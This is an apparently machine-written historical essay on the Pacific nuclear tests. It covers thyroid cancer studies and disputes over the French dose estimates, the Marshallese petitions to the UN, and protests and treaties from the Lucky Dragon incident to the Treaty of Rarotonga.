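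In *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007) report that they screened 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo, about 60 per cent of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers. That count is hard to compare with the NCI projection because screening finds small tumours that ordinary medical care would miss.

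### The dispute over Centaure

The military division of France's atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), published the official doses in 2006. That July, the government said in reply to a written question from the deputy Moyne-Bressand (2006) that only six tests had produced "significant" fallout. The CEA reconstructed doses for six tests and left out the other 35.

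The test that matters most for the number of people affected is Centaure, a 4-kiloton explosion under a balloon at Moruroa on 17 July 1974. Forecasters expected the cloud to rise to 8,500 metres and drift north. It rose only to 5,200 metres, and the wind took it west to Tahiti, where most of the territory's people lived. It arrived in heavy rain two days after the explosion, and the authorities again did not warn the population.

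For the area around Papeete, Tahiti's main town, the CEA calculated a dose of 0.45 mSv for adults and 1.19 mSv for one-year-olds. Philippe and colleagues compared its working papers with documents that France had declassified in 2013, and found two apparent errors:

- The CEA used the fallout that landed at Tahiti's monitoring station on 19 July alone, 2.5 million becquerels per square metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Over the whole episode, the station recorded 3.4 million.
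- A map from 1974 put the fallout around Papeete at 0.1 to 0.3 times the level at the station. Later official copies changed the upper figure to 0.2, and the CEA used 0.13.

Correcting the first error and taking the top of the original range for the second gives

(3.4 ÷ 2.5) × (0.3 ÷ 0.13) ≈ 3.1

The doses from the ground, the passing cloud and inhaled air therefore roughly triple. The dose from food does not depend on these two figures, so the total dose only about doubles, to 0.94 mSv for adults and 2.03 mSv for one-year-olds.

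The doubling has a large legal effect because France refuses compensation to people whose dose stayed below 1 mSv in a year. By official figures, about 11,000 people passed that threshold. Philippe and colleagues estimate that about 110,000 people, or 90 per cent of the population, may have passed it.

"May" matters in that sentence because their central estimate for adults in Papeete is slightly under 1 mSv, even using the highest ratio on the map. Only the upper limit, 1.10 mSv, exceeds 1 mSv. They had no measurements of food from the smaller islands, and their computer model of the cloud gave about a tenth of the radioactivity that instruments had recorded on Tahiti. Their figure is best read as the number of people for whom the evidence cannot rule out a dose above 1 mSv. That is a fair test for a law meant to give claimants the benefit of the doubt, but it does not show that the average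 Tahitian adult received such a dose. On the other hand, nobody has added the doses from the 35 tests that the CEA left out.

Their case against the CEA's maximum figures for the smaller communities is stronger. For Aldebaran, the CEA assumed people in the Gambier Islands drank from the main village's stream-fed supply. Rainwater from roofs was about 20 times as contaminated. Counting rainwater and recalculating the dose from fallout on the ground raise the maximum dose for a one-year-old from 9.4 to 24.6 mSv. For a test called Rigel, the CEA based its doses for Tureia mainly on one measurement of rain, and assumed people there drank half as much water as other Polynesians. Changing these and similar assumptions multiplies the maximum dose by 10 to 20.

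The French compensation committee has defended the official doses by saying that international experts validated them. It is referring to the *Rapport sur l'examen par des experts internationaux de l'exposition du public*, which the IAEA (AIEA in French) prepared at France's request in 2009 and 2010. The experts thought the true doses might be even lower than the CEA's estimates. But Philippe and colleagues point out that the experts assumed all the CEA's data and calculations were correct, so they could not have found either of the errors about Centaure. The French nuclear safety authority has since published a 54-page report on the doses on Tahiti from this explosion alone (ASNR, 2025).

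### Looking for thyroid cancer in Polynesia

de Vathaire, Zidane and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, tested whether people with thyroid cancer had received larger doses than similar people without it. They compared 395 patients, diagnosed between 1984 and 2016, with 555 others of the same sex and about the same age. Interviewers asked about diet, homes, pregnancies and family illness. Group discussions on each archipelago helped to establish what people ate at the time of the tests, work reported in *Behavior and Food Consumption Pattern of the French Polynesian Population*.

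The average doses were almost identical, at 4.7 mGy for the patients and 4.6 mGy for the others. De Vathaire and colleagues found no clear link between dose and cancer. They did find a statistically significant trend in one analysis, which left out patients with very small tumours, but two related analyses did not confirm it.

This is weak evidence that the tests were harmless, because the study was far too small to detect the effect that scientists would expect. In earlier research on children exposed to radiation, each gray to the thyroid added about 7.7 times the normal risk. The Polynesian patients had received an average of 2.9 mGy before the age of 15, which would raise their risk by

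7.7 × 0.0029 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent. No study of 395 patients could reliably find that. At that dose, the statistical range of the study's main result allows anything from no increase to one of nearly 50 per cent.

De Vathaire and colleagues therefore also projected 29 extra thyroid cancers (range 8 to 97) among everyone who lived through the atmospheric tests, on top of 1,524 that would have occurred anyway. They give the increase as 2.3 per cent, although 29 out of 1,524 is 1.9 per cent.

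French Polynesia has a very high rate of thyroid cancer, and many people there blame the tests. Nunez, in *OverView of infectious and non-infectious diseases in French Polynesia in 2025*, gives reasons to doubt that fallout is the main cause. Studies found an even higher rate in New Caledonia, a French territory with no nuclear tests. Polynesians born before 1950 have also had nearly the same rate as those born later, who were children or not yet born when the tests began. In addition, more screening finds more tumours. These are good arguments about the overall rate, but they cannot rule out an extra 29 cases, which would be too few to detect among 1,500.

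### Why a real increase may leave no one with proof

Claims programmes and courts need to know how likely it is that radiation caused one person's illness. The usual measure is the probability of causation:

PC = ERR / (1 + ERR)

Excess relative risk (ERR) is the extra risk from radiation as a fraction of the normal risk. If the normal risk is 1, an exposed person's total risk is 1 + ERR, and the probability of causation (PC) is the share of that total due to radiation, ERR / (1 + ERR). A claimant who must show that radiation "more likely than not" caused a cancer needs a PC above 50 per cent, and therefore an ERR above 1.

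Land and colleagues work through the case of a woman who received 40 mGy to the thyroid at the age of 12 and developed thyroid cancer at 62. A girl of that age on Majuro in 1954 received about that much from all the tests. For women, the risk per gray depends on age at exposure:

ERR per gray = 1.05 × e^(−0.83 × (12 − 30) / 10) ≈ 4.7

Multiplying by 0.04 gray gives 0.19. Adjustments for the uncertainty in the estimates and for the slow delivery of the dose bring the average to 0.17, so

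PC = 0.17 / 1.17 ≈ 15 per cent

If 100 women in a large group with the same history would have had thyroid cancer without the tests, an ERR of 0.17 means there will be 117 cases. The tests caused 17 of them, but no medical examination can show which. Each of the 117 women has the same 15 per cent probability that the tests caused her cancer, so under a "more likely than not" rule they all lose their claims, including the 17 whose cancers the tests did cause. Even at the top of the 90 per cent uncertainty range, the ERR is only about 0.6 and the PC 38 per cent.

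By contrast, Land and colleagues project 12 extra thyroid cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae, compared with 0.6 expected without the exposure. That gives an excess relative risk (ERR) of 20 and a probability of causation (PC) of 95 per cent, so almost any thyroid cancer patient in this group could meet the test.

The formula can hurt claimants because it counts additional cancers, and so may miss a person who would have developed cancer anyway but developed it ten years earlier because of the radiation. Partly because individual proof is so hard to obtain, the tribunal that later heard Marshallese claims used a list of illnesses that it presumed the tests had caused.

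### Classified records

A 1954 Los Alamos memo reported the American urine results to the Atomic Energy Commission. Government scientists used them for thyroid estimates in 1985, but only for the people of Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrik. The NCI's rough 2004 study was, as far as its researchers knew, the first systematic estimate of doses and cancers for the whole country.

The Marshall Islands had settled its claims long before then. In an early text of the *Compact of Free Association* (1980), the United States accepted responsibility for compensation, including for claims that "in the future may arise". The surviving copy carries a mark from the Energy Department's declassification office. The Marshallese negotiators had to put a price on injuries without any estimate of how many people on the southern atolls would fall ill.

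The French records belonged to two military services, which Philippe names as the Joint Radiological Safety Service and the Joint Biological Control Service. France sent summaries to the United Nations during the tests, but published no official estimate of the population's doses until 1997. In *Les polynésiens et les essais nucléaires* (2017), the Assemblée de la Polynésie française complains of a 39-year silence after the first explosion. The defence ministry's long 2006 report on the tests did not cite the original measurements. When France began taking compensation claims in 2010, it judged them using dose tables based on records that were still secret.

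France declassified hundreds of these documents in 2013. A note from December 2016, quoted at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, concluded from such documents that people on Tureia had received doses far above the limits of the time. The Centaure re-estimate and *Toxique*, a book by Philippe and the journalist Tomas Statius, followed in 2021. In its 2024–25 session, the Assemblée nationale held an inquiry at which the CEA's director of military applications testified under oath. The inquiry also heard that nobody had asked the state's radiation protection institute for a systematic study of the tests before 1975. On 1 December 2026, a bill to widen compensation came up for its second reading despite the government's reservations, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *En Polynésie, la longue bataille des victimes des essais nucléaires* (2026).

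The new documents did not help claimants on every point. De Vathaire and colleagues had used the old summaries in the first phase of their thyroid study and found a link between childhood dose and cancer. When they recalculated that phase with the original measurements, the average dose rose from 2.7 to 4.7 mGy, the highest dose barely changed, and the link was no longer statistically significant.

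Some gaps will remain even if governments answer the UN's 2026 call for declassification. Philippe and colleagues found no measurements of vegetables from the Papeete market in July 1974, and de Vathaire and colleagues attribute most of the thyroid dose to leafy vegetables and most of it to that year. Other information exists but is hard to obtain. French Polynesia's cancer registry did not take part in the second phase of the thyroid study, so the researchers had to find patients through hospitals and private doctors.

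## Petitions to the United Nations and the legal defence of testing

On 20 April 1954, seven weeks after Castle Bravo, Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. They had no dose estimates, but they knew that people from Rongelap and Utrik had burns, nausea, hair loss and low blood counts, and that nobody could promise a full recovery. The petition led India to propose asking the International Court of Justice whether the tests were lawful, and American officials worked hard to prevent the referral.

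### How a petition worked

The UN Trusteeship Council, which supervised trust territories, could accept petitions and examine them "in consultation with the Administering Authority", according to the United Nations. This authority was the state that governed the territory, so the Council had to consult the government that the petitioners were complaining about.

Almost anyone could send a petition. In July 1954 the Council also had one about the Pacific tests from an American, Martin Haase, and one about trust territories in general from the International League for the Rights of Man. A six-member committee examined each petition and tried to agree on a draft resolution, and then the full Council of twelve voted. Six of the twelve, including the United States, governed trust territories. The Council could make recommendations to a governing state but could not give orders.

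In the trusteeship agreement, the UN Security Council (1947) also designated the Pacific islands a "strategic area", the only trust territory of that kind. The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, was therefore in charge of UN supervision, though the Trusteeship Council did most of the work on its behalf. The United States closed Bikini and Enewetak to the UN's visiting missions, and the Security Council never considered the closures. When the Marshallese petition arrived, Murphy (1954) told American diplomats in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Mission at the United Nations* that the UN should not send the Security Council a special note about it.

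Petitioners had no right to see the governing state's reply before the committee met. The League asked for that right in its petition, and the Soviet Union proposed granting it. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* (1954), the Council rejected the proposal by 6 votes to 5 on the same afternoon that it decided the Marshallese petition.

### The petition of 1954

Eleven members of a committee that acted for the Marshallese Congress between its sessions signed the petition, along with 100 other citizens. The full text is in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People Concerning the Trust Territory* (1954). Several of the leaders worked for the American administration, including a district judge and Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools, who later spoke for the petitioners in New York. The petitioners wrote that, apart from this complaint,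 they had found the American administration by far the most agreeable in their memory.

They made two requests. The first was that all experiments with lethal weapons in the area "be immediately ceased". The second applied only if the tests were "absolutely necessary for the eventual well being of all the people of this world" and could not take place anywhere else. In that case, they asked the Americans to:

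- move people and their valuables to a safe distance before each explosion;
- teach islanders how to protect themselves, since the people of Rongelap had drunk contaminated water without knowing the danger;
- set aside enough money to pay for land, houses and other possessions if people had to leave;
- train Marshallese health workers to detect and avoid the hazards.

Much of the petition was about land. About 11,000 people lived on the atolls, and the population was growing quickly. The petitioners asked "Where next?" because Japan had fortified the best parts of six atolls, the Americans were keeping Kwajalein Island as well as Bikini and Enewetak, and now the people of Rongelap and Utrik could not go home.

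### The votes of July 1954

Three proposals reached the Council. Gerig's State Department memorandum, *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, lists how each country voted.

| Proposal | Main content | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Council: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Stop the tests and return the land | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 9, 2 |
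| India | Seek the Court's opinion and suspend tests until it comes | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 7, 3 on these two points |
| Belgium, Britain and France | Recommend precautions if the United States considers more tests necessary | 3, 3, 0 | 9, 3, 0 |

The Council adopted the third proposal on 15 July as resolution 1082 (XIV). The six governing powers voted for it, along with China, El Salvador and Haiti. India, Syria and the Soviet Union voted against. The resolution would have passed 8 to 3 without the United States' vote, but the six members that governed no trust territory split 3 to 3. Two of the three sponsors, Britain and France, later tested their own bombs in the Pacific.

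After striking the provisions on the Court and the suspension from the Indian draft, the Council approved the three remaining paragraphs one at a time, the first unanimously. It then rejected the amended draft as a whole. The British and French delegates explained that they wanted to avoid "putting the Council in a ridiculous situation".

Supporters of the joint resolution said it gave the petitioners what they had asked for. The French delegate claimed that the paragraph on further tests used the petitioners' exact terms, but it did not. The petitioners had set two conditions: that the tests be absolutely necessary for the good of everyone in the world, and that no other site be available. The Council recommended precautions if the United States "considers it necessary in the interests of world peace and security" to test again. This wording dropped the condition about other sites and let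 the United States judge whether the tests were necessary. The Council did ask for the precautions in the petition, and for measures to ensure that no inhabitants "are again endangered".

The petitioners' moderation also counted against them. China's delegate argued that they had tacitly accepted the legality of the tests by not questioning it. That is a poor inference, since their letter's first request was to stop the tests. Offering a fallback was reasonable for people who expected a refusal, but it let the Council grant the fallback and ignore the first request.

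The American delegate, Mason Sears, said secret information led him to believe there was no chance of another such accident. Britain's delegate wanted the Council to note American assurances that the exposed people would suffer no permanent damage to their health. Later projections of thyroid cancer on Rongelap show that those assurances were wrong.

### Why the question never reached the Court

India's delegate, whom the records call Mr Singh, set out the legal case against the tests. Article 5 of the trusteeship agreement listed what the United States could do in the islands for international security, and nuclear tests were not on the list. Article 6 required the United States to protect the islanders' health and land. Bravo had shown that a test could breach these duties by accident, and nobody could guarantee that this would not happen again. The United States refused to give the Council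 information on the tests, on the grounds that the agreement exempted areas closed for security reasons. Singh replied that the harm had occurred outside the closed areas.

In reply, the United States relied on the opening words of Article 5, which say that the territory shall "play its part in the maintenance of international peace and security". American officials added that the UN had made the islands a strategic area after the first two tests there. This is a fair argument that the agreement did not forbid every test. It is a much weaker answer to Article 6, because a general duty to support world peace does not obviously cancel that article's specific duty to protect people's health.

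In *Reference of Legal Questions re Marshall Islands Nuclear Tests to ICJ*, State Department lawyer Meeker (1954) advised that the American position was "not invincible" and that officials should make every effort to keep the question out of the International Court of Justice. He knew of no legal basis for excluding India's proposal from the UN General Assembly's agenda.

The State Department's *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion* told American delegates to publicly claim a "clear right" to test, but the explanation it gave them was less confident. The department could not predict how the Court would rule, partly because it expected politics to influence the judges. It did not want the United States to be seen ignoring "even an advisory opinion", so it asked friendly governments for support and planned to insist on a two-thirds majority. India did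 not raise the matter at that session.

An advisory opinion would not have bound the United States, but officials went to great trouble to avoid one, which is good evidence that they thought it would make testing politically harder. That prospect was probably the most leverage the petition ever had.

### The second petition

In March 1956 the Americans told the Marshallese that another series of tests was coming. A UN mission was visiting Majuro at the time, and the committee of the Marshallese Congress gave it a letter repeating both requests of 1954. *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (McCool, 1956), a set of documents circulated to the Atomic Energy Commission, includes these papers. The committee wrote that the United States had ignored the first request and partly met the second. It praised the medical care and housing of the Rongelap people, who were still living on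 a small island at Majuro, but noted that the owners of Bikini and Enewetak had received neither their land nor compensation.

The draft American reply was much more detailed than the assurances of 1954. President Eisenhower had decided that the tests must go on, after a search found no other suitable site. The United States would set a warning area with no inhabited islands, place monitors on 16 islands and make four survey flights after each explosion. It would hold no test if there was "any possibility" of effects outside the danger area. The draft also conceded that the Marshallese had cause for dissatisfaction over their land claims.

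India's V. K. Krishna Menon argued that a trust territory belonged to no single country and was the responsibility of the UN as a whole. He also objected to the mention of Eisenhower, because delegates could criticise a government but not a head of state. On 29 March the Council voted 9 to 4 for a resolution that repeated the call for precautions and asked for urgent settlement of the Bikini and Enewetak claims. Burma, India, Syria and the Soviet Union opposed it, and Guatemala did not vote. A British minister told the House of Commons that he thought the recommendations on safety and compensation would be carried out (Hansard, 1956).

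Fifty of the 67 Marshall Islands tests took place after that vote. None of them exposed people as heavily as Bravo had, so the extra precautions may have helped. But the promise about the danger area was probably too strong. Twenty tests left measurable fallout on other atolls, and only 17 tests took place before 1956, so at least three of the 20 must have come after the vote.

### Margolis against McDougal and Schlei

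In 1955 Emanuel Margolis argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that the hydrogen bomb tests were unlawful, a question that India could not bring to the Court. Myres McDougal and Norbert Schlei replied in the same volume that the tests were lawful measures for security. McDougal (1955) gives a shorter version of the defence in *The Hydrogen Bomb Tests and the International Law of the Sea* and summarises the case he was answering.

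Margolis's main argument was about the sea:

1. Every state is free to sail, fly and fish on the high seas.
2. A state may restrict this freedom only under police powers that rest on general custom, or under a treaty, which binds only the states that signed it.
3. The American warning area covered 400,000 square miles and interfered with navigation, flight and fishing.
4. Neither kind of power allowed such an area, so the tests were unlawful.

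He argued separately that the tests broke the UN Charter, the trusteeship agreement, and rules against polluting international waters and air.

McDougal rejected the second step. He described the law of the sea as a continuous process in which governments make claims and other governments accept or reject them. They had long accepted many limits on navigation and fishing, such as those imposed by territorial waters, customs zones and naval exercises. In his view, governments judged claims by whether they were reasonable, considering all the interests involved. He admitted that the American claim had no close precedent, but thought it was reasonable. He argued that the warning areas were temporary and had hardly affected shipping or fishing, and that the tests prepared the United States and its allies to defend themselves against an enemy that might have similar weapons. Without effective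 arms control, he saw no reasonable alternative.

Later law has favoured McDougal's method, and few lawyers would still call freedom of the seas absolute. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas requires states to use their freedoms with "reasonable regard" for the interests of others, and coastal states may now control fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore.

His factual premises have held up less well. In judging the burden on others, he counts interference with ships and fishing fleets but not the people on whom fallout landed. By the time the editorial appeared, the United States had already paid Japan for losses that included the illness of a fishing crew. His claim that there was no alternative is partly right. An American halt carried a real risk while the Soviet Union was still testing, and the largest bombs were hard to test anywhere else. But the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric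 tests showed that the two rivals could stop them together and continue developing weapons by testing underground.

McDougal also assumed that the United States was using territory "over which it has jurisdiction". The trusteeship agreement granted full powers of administration and jurisdiction, but subject to its other provisions, including the duty to protect the inhabitants. Margolis's argument from the agreement, which McDougal's editorial mentions only in a footnote, is therefore stronger than his argument about the sea. The International Court has since recognised a duty to prevent activities from causing significant harm to other states, which also strengthens the pollution argument. That does not prove the tests were unlawful in 1954, since courts generally judge conduct by the law of its time.

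A deeper problem with McDougal's theory is that if governments make the law by tolerating or rejecting each other's claims, only officials can object. Japan and India could take part in that process, but the Marshallese had no government of their own to reject the claim, and the United States, which spoke for them, was making it.

### The return to the UN

The Marshall Islands can now raise the matter as a state. On 7 October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, adopted its first resolution on the nuclear legacy, *Technical assistance and capacity-building to address the human rights implications* (51/35), without a vote. The United States explained its position. In a second resolution in 2024, 57/26, the Council asked the UN human rights office to report on what prevents the Marshallese from fully enjoying their rights.

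The office presented that report on 1 October 2026. According to the Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026), the office recommended that the United States declassify its information on the nuclear legacy, including testing records and radiation exposure data. It also recommended that the international community, through the Trusteeship Council, consider steps to acknowledge and apologise for the tests' effects on human rights. The Marshallese delegation reminded the meeting that the Trusteeship Council had let the tests continue after the Marshallese people petitioned the UN to stop them. The United States, which had left the Human Rights Council in 2025, did not take part.

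Six days later the Council adopted a third resolution by consensus. Samoa presented it for a group of eight Pacific states, including Kiribati, where Britain and the United States had also tested nuclear weapons. The resolution asks the human rights office to continue its technical assistance to the Marshall Islands, according to PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026).

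These texts assign work to UN staff but impose no legal duty on the United States. The Council's decisions do not bind states, as Reuters' *UN passes climate change motion after Marshall Islands drops fossil fuels focus* notes, although they help to shape international standards. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, said in its 2024 report that a shortage of UN funds had seriously constrained its work to help the Marshall Islands under the first resolution. The call for declassification, like any pressure over the claims tribunal's unpaid awards, is a recommendation to a government that was absent from the Council.

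An apology through the Trusteeship Council would face a different obstacle. The Council suspended its work in 1994, after the last trust territory became independent. If it met again, its members would be the five permanent members of the Security Council. It decides by simple majority, so Britain, France and the United States could block an apology with their three votes.

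## Protest, diplomacy and treaties

On 14 March 1954, five weeks before the Marshallese sent their petition, a tuna boat reached the Japanese port of Yaizu with 23 sick men aboard. They had been exposed to fallout from Castle Bravo, as had the people of Rongelap. Unlike the islanders, the crew came from an independent country with newspapers, universities and a foreign ministry, and their illness became world news within days.

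### Lucky Dragon No. 5

The boat, the *Daigo Fukuryu Maru* (*Lucky Dragon No. 5*), had been fishing 14 miles outside the official Danger Area. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that the crew had no warning of the test and that American radar and spotter planes missed the boat. White ash fell on the deck for hours. The men spent two weeks sailing home with the ash on board and developed burns, nausea and hair loss.

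An early estimate put their exposure at about 70 roentgens. Merrill Eisenbud, the Atomic Energy Commission's health and safety chief, thought the true figure could be 2, 10 or 100 times higher. Later research put it at 290 roentgens, about 74 times the limit for the testers' staff. In September the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died of liver disease. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American doctors suspected hepatitis from blood transfusions. He had needed the transfusions to treat the effects of the fallout, so the fallout led to his death under either explanation.

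The boat's catch went to market before anyone tested it. Japanese inspectors then began checking other boats, and by the end of the year they had condemned more than 450 tonnes of tuna from hundreds of them. In July the State Department learned that a cannery on the American west coast had found three radioactive tuna from Japan. The department decided not to tell its embassy in Tokyo for the time being.

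For security reasons, American specialists refused to tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained. Japanese chemists analysed it themselves and published the results, since Japan had no atomic secrecy rules. They found uranium-237, which forms when fast neutrons hit ordinary uranium. The physicist Joseph Rotblat inferred that much of Bravo's energy had come from splitting uranium, which meant that hydrogen bombs could produce far more fallout than the public had been led to expect. The people of Rongelap, who had similar injuries, had no chemists of their own to analyse the ash.

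American officials were discussing compensation within three days of the boat's return. In July the ambassador, John Allison, reported that Prime Minister Yoshida had come close to asking for $4.2 million before the Japanese foreign ministry talked the figure down to $1 million. Allison wanted to settle quickly to avoid bad publicity. After Kuboyama died, the United States gave his widow a cheque for a million yen, about $2,800, and in January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million. Japan accepted this *ex gratia* payment as full settlement of all claims from the 1954 tests. Most of it went to the fishing industry, and each surviving crewman received about 2 million yen, or $5,500. Men from the other contaminated boats received nothing for any damage to their health. Some sued the Japanese government in 2016 and lost.

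The affair also started a mass movement. Women in the Suginami district of Tokyo helped launch a petition against hydrogen bombs that had more than 30 million signatures by August 1955, equal to about a third of Japan's population. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea on 30 April 1954, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking the agreement. They accepted that a moratorium might bring political advantages but expected these to be brief.

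### From moratorium to treaty

In the later 1950s, scientists found strontium-90 from the tests in milk and children's teeth thousands of kilometres from any test site. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so the body stores it in bone. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists.

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain rushed to finish their planned series before stopping too, with the final explosions in the Marshall Islands in August and the final British ones at Kiritimati in September. All three powers observed a moratorium from November.

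The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States then held its Pacific tests at Kiritimati instead of Enewetak, partly because American officials did not want another dispute about exploding bombs in a UN trust territory. This change of site may be the most concrete result of the Marshallese petitions, but it also moved the risk to the people of a British colony, who could not petition the Trusteeship Council.

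In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders.

Historians disagree about why the three governments signed. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against the bomb, gives public pressure much of the credit. The National Security Archive likewise links the treaty to Bravo and the campaign for a moratorium that followed. The terms fit this explanation well, because the governments gave up the kind of testing that people were protesting about and kept the rest. The timing fits less well. The United States offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and again with Britain in September 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,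 rejected both offers, then accepted much the same idea in July 1963. Protests in London and St Louis cannot explain why he changed his mind. By then he had completed an enormous series of tests, come close to war over Cuba and fallen out with China.

Self-interest helps explain why American generals accepted the treaty. The United States carried out its first fully contained underground test in Nevada in September 1957, and dozens more followed after the moratorium ended. The Joint Chiefs made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support, and the country conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. This argument is weaker for the Soviet Union, which had hardly tested underground by 1963. Both sides also had a practical reason to leave underground tests out, because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes, while other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion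 from far away. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three.

Kennedy also feared proliferation. In March 1963 he warned that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and during the Moscow talks he had his negotiator sound out Khrushchev about stopping China's programme. But the treaty did little to stop new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. China and France refused to sign, and India later tested its first device underground, which the treaty allowed.

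Public pressure probably decided which tests the governments gave up, and they could accept the loss because they could still test underground. Proliferation helps explain Kennedy's urgency but explains little of what the treaty did. The treaty still brought a large health benefit, since strontium-90 in food fell sharply after the mid-1960s. But it did not protect French Polynesia. All 41 French atmospheric tests there took place after it came into force.

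### Frigates, unions and a broken embassy tie

Norman Kirk became New Zealand's prime minister in late 1972 after promising to oppose the French tests. In June 1973 his government sent the frigate *Otago* towards Moruroa with a cabinet minister, Fraser Colman, aboard. The ship stayed in international waters but entered the zone that France had told ships to avoid. Its crew watched an explosion on 21 July. A second frigate, *Canterbury*, took over, and its crew watched another explosion a week later. An Australian navy tanker refuelled the frigates.

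New Zealand's prime minister, Norman Kirk, sent the frigates to witness the tests, not to stop them by force. He wanted witnesses whom France could not dismiss as cranks or arrest as trespassers. France treated private protesters much more roughly. French sailors rammed the yacht *Vega* in 1972, and the following year they boarded it and beat its skipper, David McTaggart. Australian and New Zealand unions refused to handle French ships, aircraft and mail, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations with France.

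France exploded three more bombs in the air that August and seven in 1974, including Centaure, whose cloud reached Tahiti. In June 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it at the International Court of Justice, France announced that it would move its tests underground. The protests probably hastened the move, but France was also able to make it, having tested underground in Algeria from 1961. As in 1963, a testing state stopped sending fallout over its neighbours when it could keep developing weapons underground.

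### The Rainbow Warrior

In May 1985 the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* moved about 300 people from Rongelap to another atoll. They had asked to leave because they no longer trusted American assurances that their home was safe. The ship then went to Auckland to prepare for a protest voyage to Moruroa. On the night of 10 July, French secret agents sank it at its berth with two bombs, and Fernando Pereira, a photographer, drowned.

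New Zealand police arrested two of the agents, Alain Mafart and Dominique Prieur, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences. The French government first denied responsibility, then admitted it in September, after its defence minister resigned. France wanted the agents back and held up some New Zealand exports. New Zealand feared France would also block its butter from the European market.

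The two governments asked the UN Secretary-General to settle the matter, and he gave his ruling in July 1986:

- France had to apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million.
- New Zealand had to hand over the agents, who would spend three years at a French military base on Hao atoll.
- France could not oppose New Zealand's butter quota for the next two years or obstruct its trade in other ways.

France paid, but it took both agents home early, one on medical grounds and the other because she was pregnant. In 1990 an arbitration tribunal found that France had broken the agreement. The tribunal ordered no further penalty but recommended that the two countries set up a friendship fund and that France give it $2 million. Separately, France paid Greenpeace about $8 million and compensated Pereira's family.

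New Zealand got an apology and money within a year because France had attacked a ship in its harbour and New Zealand held two of the culprits. The settlement gave nothing to people exposed to fallout and did not limit testing. The trade clause is also sobering for small states considering a boycott, because France had more economic power over New Zealand than New Zealand had over France.

### The last French series

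France stopped testing in 1992 under a moratorium. In May 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent, France agreed to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing (The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing*). A month later the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests at Moruroa and Fangataufa.

The reaction was much wider than in 1973. Shoppers in many countries stopped buying French wine. Australia barred the French company Dassault from bidding to supply jet trainers, and France recalled its ambassador to Australia. After the first explosion on 5 September, rioters in Tahiti burned part of the airport terminal.

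Chirac stopped after six tests, in January 1996. It is hard to say how much the protests contributed. French officials said they had the data they needed to design weapons by computer simulation, which was also their stated reason for testing. A stronger sign of the protests' influence is France's announcement in August 1995 that it would support a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. Britain and France signed and ratified the resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone* reports that the treaty is still not in force because nine more countries, including the United States, China and Russia, must ratify it.

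### The Treaty of Rarotonga

Pacific governments opened the Treaty of Rarotonga for signature on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and it took effect on 11 December 1986, according to Pasifika TV's *Marshall Islands signs Rarotonga Treaty*. Its members may not make, station or test nuclear weapons in their territory, or dump radioactive waste at sea in the treaty zone. They can still let nuclear-armed ships visit, a concession to countries allied with the United States. Vanuatu considered the text too weak and stayed out for ten years.

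None of the members had nuclear weapons to give up. The states that did could accept obligations through three protocols.

| Protocol | Obligation | Open to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply the treaty's bans in their own territories in the zone | Britain, France, United States | Britain and France have ratified; the United States has only signed |
| 2 | Do not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members | Those three, China and Russia | All but the United States have ratified |
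| 3 | Do not test anywhere in the zone | The same five | All but the United States have ratified |

Britain, France and the United States signed the protocols in March 1996, two months after the last French test. For more than ten years before that, the treaty had placed no obligation on France, the only state exploding bombs in the zone. France could not now lawfully resume testing at Moruroa without leaving the protocols. President Obama asked the US Senate to approve them in 2011, but the Senate has not done so.

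The Marshall Islands lies just north of the zone's boundary. It signed the treaty in Majuro on 3 March 2025, the country's day of remembrance for nuclear victims, which PINA describes as a step towards ratification. NTI's *South Pacific Nuclear-Free Zone (SPNFZ) Treaty of Rarotonga*, last updated in April 2026, does not include it among the 13 ratifying states. The treaty provides for the zone to expand to include its territory once the country ratifies. At the signing, President Hilda Heine acknowledged that her country had yet to sign several other important nuclear treaties, according to Asia Pacific Report's *Marshall Islands signs treaty banning nuclear weapons in the South Pacific*. Such decisions are delicate because of the country's compact with the United States, which runs a missile range at Kwajalein and has authority over defence.

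### Assistance under the ban treaty

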